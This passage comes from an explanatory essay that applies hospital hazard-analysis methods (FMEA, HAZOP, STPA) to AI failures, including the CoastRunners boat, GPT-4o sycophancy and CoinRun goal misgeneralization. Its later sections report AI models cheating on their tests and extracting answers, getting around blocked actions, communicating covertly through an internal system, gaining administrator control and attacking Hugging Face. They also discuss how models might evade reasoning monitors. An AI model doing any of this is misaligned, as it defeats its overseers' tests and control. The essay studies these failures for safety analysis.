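The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Two researchers then independently judged which risks appeared on both lists. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the difficult cases were partial matches. For example, the FMEA group listed a failure to learn of a patient's special requirements, while the SWIFT group listed only transport needs. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion.

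| List | Risks | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| Healthcare FMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

The overlap was no better for the risks that seemed most serious. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including the risk of recording an incorrect dose, had no match at all.

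Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks neither group had found. They borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If few fish in the second catch carry a mark, the lake must hold many more than the biologist has caught. Here the two lists are the two catches. With each partial match counted as half, the overlap is about 22.75 risks, and a standard formula gives:

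estimated total = (61 + 1) × (72 + 1) ÷ (22.75 + 1) − 1 ≈ 190

The two groups together listed about 110 different risks, so about 80 would have been on neither list. The method assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But both groups will have found the obvious risks, and they had the same facilitators and diagram. Both facts increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low.

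Nine of the ten participants nevertheless believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in the care of patients.

Each group had only five people, and one workshop was three times as long as the other, so the differences may have come from the people or the time available rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues report that even the two antibiotic teams, which applied the same method to the same process and mapped it in similar ways, had only a small number of risks in common.

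Published hazard analyses show a similar spread. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 analyses, with lists ranging from 7 to 594 entries. Even among FMEAs of radiosurgery, a single type of treatment, the lists ranged from 99 to 409 entries. The reviewers extracted 579 high-risk failure modes in patients' treatment, of which about 317 were distinct and only six appeared more than 15 times. The reviewers had hoped to compare results between studies but found too little overlap. Some of this variation is legitimate, since the hospitals used different equipment and broke the process into larger or smaller steps. Even so, a hospital cannot judge from the length of its list how many of the hazards it has found.

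### What the lists lacked

Most of the missing incidents at Clatterbridge were things that staff did late or not at all. Six were delays in the process, three concerned appointment scheduling, and two were failures to take an image due that week. In another, nobody told the patient that the aim of the treatment had changed, and the last was a software fault. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that the team's discussions had focused on "erroneous actions, rather than nonactions and delays". They suspect that the rating scales contributed to this focus. A team that has to rate the severity of every entry will tend to look for physical harm, and a delay often causes none that anyone can measure.

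The omitted antibiotic doses fit the same pattern. FMEA can cover omissions, because a step that nobody carries out has failed to perform its function, but the team has to think of them unaided. In a HAZOP, the team would have used the guideword "no" to consider omissions at every step, and in an STPA the analysts must consider whether someone could withhold each command. Such prompts might well have helped the team identify the omitted doses, but none of these studies tested this.

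The missing incidents may also have been less serious than the ones on the lists, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 near misses absent from their list had significantly lower severity ratings than the failures on it. However, an earlier conference abstract from the same department, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that the incident system had recorded three of the 13 as severe or critical. Gilmore and Rowbottom also judged their missing incidents to be minor. In Erlangen, though, the failure modes added after the incidents had risk priority numbers similar to those of the modes already on the list. Kornek and colleagues suggest this is because they set aside reports of negligible problems before making the comparison. The original list covered five of the six adverse events in Erlangen, so the staff had missed one that affected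 a patient's care.

At the warfarin clinic, the largest gaps arose because the researchers had limited the task diagram, before the workshops began, to work under the service's direct control. Interviews and earlier incident investigations had pointed to communication with family doctors and other services as a major source of danger, yet this was almost absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but this did not fit the structure of the exercise, so the group set it aside and left it off the final list.

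Potts had taken part in the clinic's earlier safety work, so he and his colleagues knew what to look for when they compared the lists with that work. Still, these gaps are easy to verify, and they show that a written list can omit a hazard that participants raised.

### The risk priority number

The hospital studies also provide the clearest evidence against the risk priority number. Drawing on an engineering paper by J. B. Bowles, Shebl and colleagues object that the ratings for severity, occurrence and detectability are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

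Multiplying ranks has several odd consequences. The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different numbers. The highest is 1,000 and the next highest is 900, with nothing in between. Numbers such as 60 and 120 can each arise from 24 different combinations, which may describe very different risks. Small changes in a rating also have uneven effects. Two failures may start with the same number:

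3 × 8 × 8 = 192 and 8 × 3 × 8 = 192

If the team raises the severity of each by one point, the numbers become:

4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and 9 × 3 × 8 = 216

The failure with the lower severity now has the higher priority, although both severity ratings rose by the same amount.

On the Clatterbridge list, for example, the highest risk priority number was 400 (5 × 8 × 10), for coaching patients to control their breathing when they did not need it. Treating the wrong patient scored 40 (10 × 2 × 2) and ranked 31st out of 36. Positioning errors of less than 5 millimetres scored higher (4 × 9 × 7 = 252) than larger ones (5 × 3 × 7 = 105) because small errors are much more common. Gilmore and Rowbottom propose a three-digit code instead. They subtract one from each rating and write the results side by side, with severity first, so treating the wrong patient becomes 911. Sorting by this code puts the most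 severe failures at the top. Only four of the top ten entries under this code were also in the top ten by risk priority number.

A better formula would not help if the ratings were wrong, and there is reason to doubt them. Before the Clatterbridge team met, its members rated 34 failure modes separately. For half of the failure modes, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. The team then agreed on final scores in a two-hour meeting. Sometimes two members had been imagining different versions of the same failure, one serious but rare and the other mild but common. After the comparison with incidents, Gilmore and Rowbottom reconsidered an entry on outlining the tumour incorrectly. The team had pictured a gross error, which a colleague would probably notice. Rating a subtle error instead doubled the risk priority number from 120 to 240.

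Comparing the ratings with incident reports gave little more support. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they listed to occur at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams usually rated severity between five and seven out of ten, whereas the reports recorded minor harm or none. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the teams were imagining possible failures and the reporters knew the actual outcomes. Under-reporting would also make failures look rarer than they are.

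For a more formal check, Kornek and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the accumulating reports of each failure mode with the rate the experts had assumed. After ten months, the test showed that missing or mislabelled organs should have been rated at least 4 for occurrence ("once a month") instead of the experts' 3 ("several times a year"). The other 22 original entries had too few reports to reject the experts' ratings, which is weak evidence that those ratings were right. If a department that delivers about 940 treatment sessions a week cannot check most of its occurrence ratings in 15 months, a team working on a rarer kind of failure has little hope of doing so.

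In hospitals, as at Halden, naming a failure did not guarantee a sensible estimate of its likelihood.

### Whether STPA finds more

Advocates of STPA claim that it finds hazards that older methods miss, especially in systems that depend on software. Teikari, who did not help develop the method, wrote in 2014 that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. He added that more independent experience with it was desirable.

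There is still little independent evidence from radiotherapy. Six of the 62 analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed used STPA, and none used HAZOP. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, each co-authored one of the six. In the one Leveson co-authored, published in 2016, Todd Pawlicki and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. These numbers are hard to compare because a single FMEA row may contain several causes that an STPA analyst would list as separate scenarios. They also don't measure how many of the scenarios ever happened. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies, but they do not claim that either predicts incidents better.

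The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, sponsored an evaluation of hazard methods for digital control systems in nuclear power plants. According to *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019), the evaluators judged each method against criteria such as whether it could identify failure modes specific to digital equipment and whether it could rank risks. They concluded that no single method was sufficient. STPA did well at finding new kinds of digital failure, but fault tree analysis, which works backwards from one undesired event through the combinations of faults that could cause it, did not. These results are the evaluators' judgements of how well each method suits its task, so they don't show how many real failures a team would have found.

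In response, Sandia National Laboratories, where Williams and Clark work, developed a combined method that inserts unsafe commands from an STPA into a fault tree. Williams and Clark tried it on an invented but realistic system that pumps water to two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree yielded 36 combinations of faults that would disable the system, and the combined version yielded 256. Of these 256, 100 consisted entirely of hazardous commands, with no hardware failures.

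The increase from 36 to 256 combinations makes the change look larger than it is. The system fails only if both steam generators lose their water, so each combination needs an event on each side. The totals match 6 hardware failures on each side (6 × 6 = 36), plus 10 hazardous commands on each side (16 × 16 = 256). If that is how they arose, adding 10 events to each side multiplied the combinations by about seven. The ordinary tree left out events of this kind, so including them is a real advantage. But Williams and Clark developed the method they were demonstrating, and the plant is invented, so there is no incident record to check the result against.

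The case for STPA is therefore stronger on the range of hazards it covers, including failures like the Mars Polar Lander's, than on prediction. None of the figures above measures the share of later incidents that an STPA would have listed, so they give no recall figure to compare with FMEA's roughly 60%. There is no such figure here for HAZOP either. The SWIFT workshop at the warfarin clinic used prompts similar to HAZOP's, but it is at best indirect evidence about HAZOP.

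### Failures that staff already understood

The recall of roughly 60% comes from processes the teams carried out every day. Everyone in the antibiotic teams will have known that a nurse can miss a dose. One of the failure modes added in Erlangen was nearly as ordinary. An administrator mistypes a patient's date of birth, fails to find the existing record and creates a second one, and the doctors may then overlook earlier radiation treatment. Staff reported this seven times. Understanding such failures required no new knowledge, but the lists omitted them because nobody raised them or because they fell outside the boundary or format of the analysis.

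This makes FMEA useful on a familiar process, as long as nobody assumes the list is complete. The teams named well over half of the reported incidents in advance or from general experience, sometimes after only a few hours of work each. They also listed serious failures that had not yet appeared in any report, and a database of past incidents cannot supply these. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend a more detailed analysis for a new service, where staff have no established checks to rely on, but the team also has the least experience to draw on when filling in those details.

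The Clatterbridge software fault is the only incident in these comparisons that the researchers explicitly describe as unpredictable. It produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver. The manufacturer investigated and classified the fault as rare and unpredictable, and the list had no entry for it. The team later added "Software bug prevents use of plan", with "software error" as the cause and no preventive measure. That entry would earn only grade 1, although the team already knew about the incident when they wrote it.

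## Reconstructing the analysis for reward hacking and sycophancy

The hospital teams listed failures in work they did every day. Developers of a new AI system have less experience to draw on, because training can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. Two OpenAI systems make reasonable test cases: the boat-racing program of 2016 and an update to the chat model GPT-4o, which the company released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic. The hazard entries below are all reconstructions written with knowledge of the outcome, and none comes from OpenAI.

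### The boat race before training

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for moving along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning programs on racing games. The trained boat circled among three targets in a lagoon and scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

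Under the rules set out earlier, the analysis starts with the losses, boundary and parameters. The benchmark was meant to show how well learning programs race, so the main loss (L-1) is that researchers draw wrong conclusions about how well a program races. Another loss (L-2) is wasted computing time. The boundary includes the scoring rule because the researchers chose it as the reward. Clark and Amodei's description of the game supplies five parameters: progress along the course, speed, position relative to other boats, targets hit and score.

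They wrote that description after seeing the boat go in circles, and may have stated their assumption more clearly than anyone had before training. This gives the reconstruction some advantage over a real team.

### FMEA on the boat race

An analyst who lists the parts of the system might produce this worksheet.

| Part and function | Reconstructed failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Score counter: count points | Misses a hit or counts it twice | Wrong reward |
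| Link to the game: pass on picture and score | Delivers them late | Poor steering |
| Network: steer the boat | Fails to learn | Boat wanders |
| Training procedure: adjust the network | Makes changes that are too large | Score collapses |
| Game: simulate the race | Crashes | Lost run |

None of these rows covers the lagoon behavior, so this FMEA gets grade 0. No failure mode in the counter's row matches because the counter worked as designed.

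Some teams start instead from functions, meaning what each element contributes to the purpose of the whole.

| Function | Reconstructed failure mode | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: represent progress in the race | Rises when targets are hit, without progress | Training strengthens behaviour that does not win races | 2 |
| Training: improve racing | Improves play on this course only | Benchmark overstates skill | 0 |
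| Benchmark: compare programs | Ranks a poor racer above a good one | Wrong conclusions | 1 |

The grade is 0 or 2 depending on whether the analyst writes the score's function as "count points" or "represent progress". The researchers believed that the score represented progress, but an analyst could easily leave that belief out of the worksheet because it seems obvious.

Even if the analysis had included the right row, the team might not have acted on it. Anyone watching the boat would have noticed it circling, but the scores alone showed only a program that beat human players. With invented ratings of 3 for severity and 3 for occurrence, the risk priority number is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 if the team watches recordings and 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 if it reads only scores, because the circling is then harder to detect. Both numbers are low, and Clark and Amodei call the behaviour harmless in a video game.

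### HAZOP on the boat race

Five parameters and seven guidewords give 35 combinations, of which about 15 make sense.

| Parameter | Reconstructed deviations |
|---|---|
| Progress | No: the boat never leaves the start. Less: it stops partway. Reverse: it goes the wrong way. Other than: it leaves the course. |
| Speed | Less: it is too slow to compete. More: it is too fast for the bends. |
| Position relative to other boats | Less: it falls behind. Other than: it rams them. |
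| Targets hit | No: it misses them all. Less: it misses some. Part of: it hits only those in one stretch. More: it records more hits than the course has targets. |
| Score | No: the score stays at zero. Less: the score is too low for the run. More: the score is higher than a full run could earn. |

At five minutes each, these 15 would take an hour and a quarter. Five of them actually happened. Two of the five, going the wrong way and ramming other boats, were side effects and would have led the team to look for steering faults. The other three describe the boat's behavior in the lagoon fairly well. A team that asks how a boat could record more hits than the course has targets will soon conclude that it must hit some of them more than once. This identifies the mechanism, which is enough for grade 2.

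However, the team would have had to treat a high score as a problem. The design intent set no maximum score, so an engineer might well have dismissed "more score" as a benefit. The deviation that best describes the failure is "more score without more progress", which combines two parameters where HAZOP normally uses one. A team would have reached it only by treating the link between score and progress as part of the design intent. If the team had used only physical parameters, such as speed and position, the best match would have been "the boat leaves the course", at grade 1.

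### STPA on the boat race

The control structure has four levels. The researchers choose the reward and read the results. The training procedure adjusts the network, the network steers the boat, and the game returns a picture and a score. The hazard is (H-1) the recorded score misstates how well the program races, which leads to L-1. Treating the reward as a command gives four reconstructed unsafe control actions:

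- Withheld: the game gives no reward while the boat advances through a stretch without targets [H-1].
- Given: the game gives reward while the boat is not advancing [H-1].
- Mistimed: the game gives reward so late that training credits the wrong steering [H-1].
- Kept up for the wrong length of time: the game goes on giving reward for a target that the boat has already hit [H-1].

The analysts would then need scenarios that explain each entry. For "reward given while the boat is not advancing", one scenario is that targets reappear after a hit. Another is that the researchers' process model includes the belief that the score reflects finishing the race, so they have no reason to check the boat's position. STPA requires analysts to ask why a competent controller would make a bad decision, and here the answer is the assumption Clark and Amodei later described.

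These entries earn grade 2. They reach grade 3 if the analysts turn the hazard into a constraint that a computer can check, such as "the score must not keep rising unless the boat advances". To write these entries, the analysts would have had to recognize reward as a command, a step that is not in the STPA handbook. If they had considered only the steering commands, they would have written entries such as "the boat turns where the course is straight", which would earn grade 1.

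### Foreseeing the gap and foreseeing the lagoon

The entries predict a gap between the score and the race, but not the particular exploit the boat found, which was timing its turns to hit three targets in a lagoon.

Predicting that some gap will exist deserves little credit because it is so easy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, calls two rewards unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. If the system may choose its actions with any mixture of probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all behaviour identically. The hazard entry "The proxy may diverge from the goal" therefore earns only grade 1, since it is true of nearly every reward a designer could write. The entries above do better because they identify where the gap lies: points come from targets, which the system can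 hit without making progress.

An engineer could also have calculated whether circling scores more than racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes. A run that hits every target once earns 600 points, or 5 per second. If three targets in one place reappear every five seconds, a boat that circles there earns 30 points every five seconds, or 6 per second, which is 20% more than it would earn by racing.

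The theory of rewards also offers a remedy. Google DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a payment for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are potential-based, a condition that Andrew Ng and two colleagues had published in 1999. For the boat, a potential-based reward could be the change in the fraction of the course completed, Φ (ignoring any discount for later rewards):

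reward for a move = Φ after the move − Φ before the move

A boat that starts a circle at 30% of the course and returns to the same point earns 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, whatever it does on the way, so the designer does not need to know where the lagoon is. Removing the three targets would have required knowing about the exploit, and the boat might have found another exploit.

### From game scores to users' approval

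Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and having people judge the program's behaviour. They wrote that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But people's approval is also a proxy, and in 2025 it contributed to a failure in a far more widely used system.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI trained the model using several reward signals, whose relative weights shaped its behaviour. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy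 in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account is compatible with this but also suggests that several changes combined to cause it. OpenAI calls that explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights of the signals or a measured rate of sycophancy.

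An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives an accurate but unwelcome answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.3 and 0.9. The total is:

reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

With w = 0.25, the accurate answer receives a reward of 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.875, which is still higher than the flattering answer's 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.825. If memory lets the model flatter users more personally and raises the thumbs score for flattery to 1.2, the flattering answer's reward rises to 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.9, which is higher than the accurate answer's. Memory affects the reward only through the thumbs signal, which would have been too weak to reverse the order without memory.

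### The tests before release

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, using prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results on behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

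Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had not explicitly told the testers to look for it. None of the release evaluations tracked it either, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The numbers were favourable but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the numbers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that this decision was apparently the biggest mistake of the episode.

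The A/B test was a weaker safeguard than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, users' preferences between answers, and usage. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of votes, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have done well on the test. The operator's screen at the level-controlled tank had the same weakness because it relied on the same sensor as the controller.

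### The three methods applied to GPT-4o

The relevant loss (L-1) is that users act on false or harmful advice. OpenAI could have written this down beforehand, since it says its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The table applies the three methods to the reward signals, memory and the release decision.

| Method | Reconstructed entry | Grade |
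|---|---|---|
| Component FMEA | The buttons record votes incorrectly | 0 |
| Component FMEA | The new training data contain factual errors | 0 |
| Component FMEA | Memory retrieves the wrong conversation | 0 |
| Functional FMEA | The feedback reward favours agreeable answers over helpful ones | 2 |
| Functional FMEA | The primary reward loses influence as developers add signals | 1 |
| Functional FMEA | Memory leads the model to repeat the user's opinions | 2 |
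| HAZOP | More approval without more accuracy | 2 |
| HAZOP | Less accuracy | 1 |
| HAZOP | Tone other than intended | 1 |
| STPA | Training rewards an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief | 2 |
| STPA | Training withholds reward from an accurate answer that the user dislikes | 2 |
| STPA | OpenAI releases the update while no test measures sycophancy | 3, if the analysts add the test |
| STPA | OpenAI keeps the update in service after users report flattery | 1 |

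A component FMEA fails here, as it did in the boat race, because the buttons worked as they should. The other methods do well, but OpenAI would have learned little from them. Its staff had already discussed sycophancy without needing a guideword to prompt them, and researchers elsewhere had measured it in 2022.

The entry about the release decision is more useful. An STPA analyst draws the feedback that each controller receives, so the diagram would show what the people approving the update knew about the model. It would have arrows for offline scores, users' reactions and testers' impressions, but none for sycophancy. The team could then have added that feedback with little work, for example by asking the old and new models 100 factual questions, contradicting every correct answer and counting how often each model retracted it. If the old model retracted 10 answers and the new one 25, the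 people approving the release would have had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the A/B test results.

### Management of change

The update changed a working system, and process engineers have a separate procedure for such changes, called management of change. It is a formal review that a plant completes before it alters equipment, materials or operating procedures. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is usually exempt. The 1974 Flixborough disaster in England is the standard example of why plants need this review. Engineers had removed a cracked reactor and joined the vessels on either side with a temporary pipe, without properly calculating the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

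US regulations for plants with highly hazardous chemicals require the operator to consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it. At the tank described earlier, the switch to a lighter solvent would have triggered this review and given the instrument engineer a reason to reconsider the sensor.

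For GPT-4o, the new reward signal would have triggered the analysis. This table lists the reconstructed questions on the left and the answers from OpenAI's two accounts on the right.

| Reconstructed question | What OpenAI reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Why make the change? | To make better use of users' feedback; a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong |
| What was the old design preventing? | The primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check |
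| How could the new signal mislead? | Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers |
| Do the changes in this release affect one another? | Each looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy |
| Which test would reveal the harm? | No release evaluation tracked sycophancy |
| Who can stop the release? | Testers raised doubts, but behaviour problems did not formally block a launch |
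| How fast can we undo it? | A full return to the old version took about 24 hours |
| Whom should we tell? | OpenAI did not announce the update proactively, because it expected a subtle one |

Some of these questions draw on hindsight, especially the one about what the old design was preventing. The questions about purpose, safety and authorization follow the regulations closely and would apply to almost any change. A company that tests adjustments separately and then combines them would also naturally ask about interactions.

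A review would have helped most by testing OpenAI's judgment that the update was minor. But a team that reviews only the changes it thinks are large will skip the ones it has underestimated. Plants avoid some of this problem by exempting only equivalent replacements from review. Under that rule, a new reward signal would need review, however small its weight. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

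The review might not have stopped the release. OpenAI had already overruled a warning from its testers, and it might also have overruled a review whose members could only advise. A review that could delay the launch until someone had run a sycophancy test would have had a better chance. OpenAI has since committed to something similar, saying it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and act on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good.

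Being able to reverse the change limited the damage. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a few days meant a very large number of conversations. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking for deeply personal advice. A team rating severity beforehand would probably have made the same mistake and rated flattery as an annoyance. Later reporting suggests that this rating would have been too low. A *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode.

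### Reward hacking after years of warnings

OpenAI had considered how sycophancy could arise but had no test for it. Reward hacking is a harder case for the idea that anticipating a failure prevents it. Researchers had described reward hacking before the boat race, and developers have known about it ever since. Many now test for it, but it still occurs in the most capable models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on reward hacking in June 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a table from that report showing how often a model cheated under different instructions. The survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but the figures are METR's. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged.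 The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had likely intended, and 70% when it was asked not to reward hack. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests around 20 attempts per instruction. If so, the differences could easily be chance, but the model cheated in most attempts under every instruction.

A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, repeated part of METR's work with OpenAI's model o3. On a task that required training a model rather than copying an existing one, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help. With a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three out of ten runs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even in so small a sample. The participant described this fix as brittle. Another language model judged which runs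 counted as cheating.

A year after METR's first report, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mainly on what METR did with such attempts:

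| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Wrong conclusions from a benchmark were also the main loss in the boat-race analysis, but much more is at stake here. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

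Three benchmarks from 2026 compare many models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests them on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. *CheatBench*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, averages ten categories of cheating, including sycophancy. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives CheatBench results for several models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which models cheated across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the highest and lowest rates.

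| Benchmark | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a version of DeepSeek-R1) |
| *CheatBench* | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Cheating rates are not comparable between benchmarks, because each offers different opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheats at a rate of 11% on *CheatBench* and 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. Differences within a benchmark are more informative. On Gray Swan's scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A high rate of reward hacking is therefore not inevitable in a capable model, and developers who worked on the problem have plausibly reduced it. The benchmarks do not show which measures made the difference.

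A low cheating rate also has more than one explanation. *CheatBench* warns that a good score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted in the benchmark. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far less such cheating, because they could have learned to evade detection.

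The failure persists, though well known, partly because the boat-race remedy has no simple counterpart for programs that write software. A computer can measure a boat's position on the course directly, but a program that writes software is usually judged by a set of tests, and those tests are the proxy it exploits. Developers can write better tests or block a particular exploit, but this is closer to removing the three targets from the lagoon than to rewarding progress along the course. According to Rogero, when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts software, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

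Using a safeguard can also weaken it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. But if they penalize the model during training for cheating that the monitor finds, the model may keep cheating and stop writing about it. In another technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed. They do this mainly to keep learned cheating from spreading into wider misalignment, rather than to stop the cheating.

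A failure can return even when developers have just observed it. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July, then removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

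## Reconstructing the analysis for goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment

In the boat race and the GPT-4o update, the fault was in the reward, which engineers could have examined before training. Goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment are faults in what the network learns, and they can occur even when the reward or the training data are exactly what the designers intended. A system diagram represents the network as a single box and doesn't show how it will behave in a new situation. The two test cases are the platform game with the coin and the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. The hazard entries are again reconstructions.

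### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the platform game, CoinRun, which researchers designed to measure how well trained programs cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles lie between them. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train a program on as many different ones as they want.

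Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the experiment in which the program went past the moved coin, and reported it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the character could reach.

The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because a character that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard program got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline program. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, checked the same point by making the coin invisible. Their program earned nearly the same reward as with the coin visible.

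More varied training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin far more often, and further randomization helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the program learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The fix took little effort, but the researchers had to know to vary the coin's position.

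After observing the failure, Langosco and colleagues still needed another experiment to find out what the program had learned. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the evidence equally well. When they made the wall permeable, the program passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. However, the program also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The critic and the component that chose the program's moves had therefore learned different proxies in the same training run.

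### Disputes over the definition

Researchers disagree about what counts as goal misgeneralization, and the choice of definition affects which hazard entries match it.

Langosco and colleagues require two things of a program in a new environment. It must earn little reward, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. To make the second condition exact, they compute the probability of the observed path in two ways:

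p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | goal) × prior probability of the goal, summed over possible goals

p(path | device) = Σ p(path | routine) × prior probability of the routine, summed over possible routines

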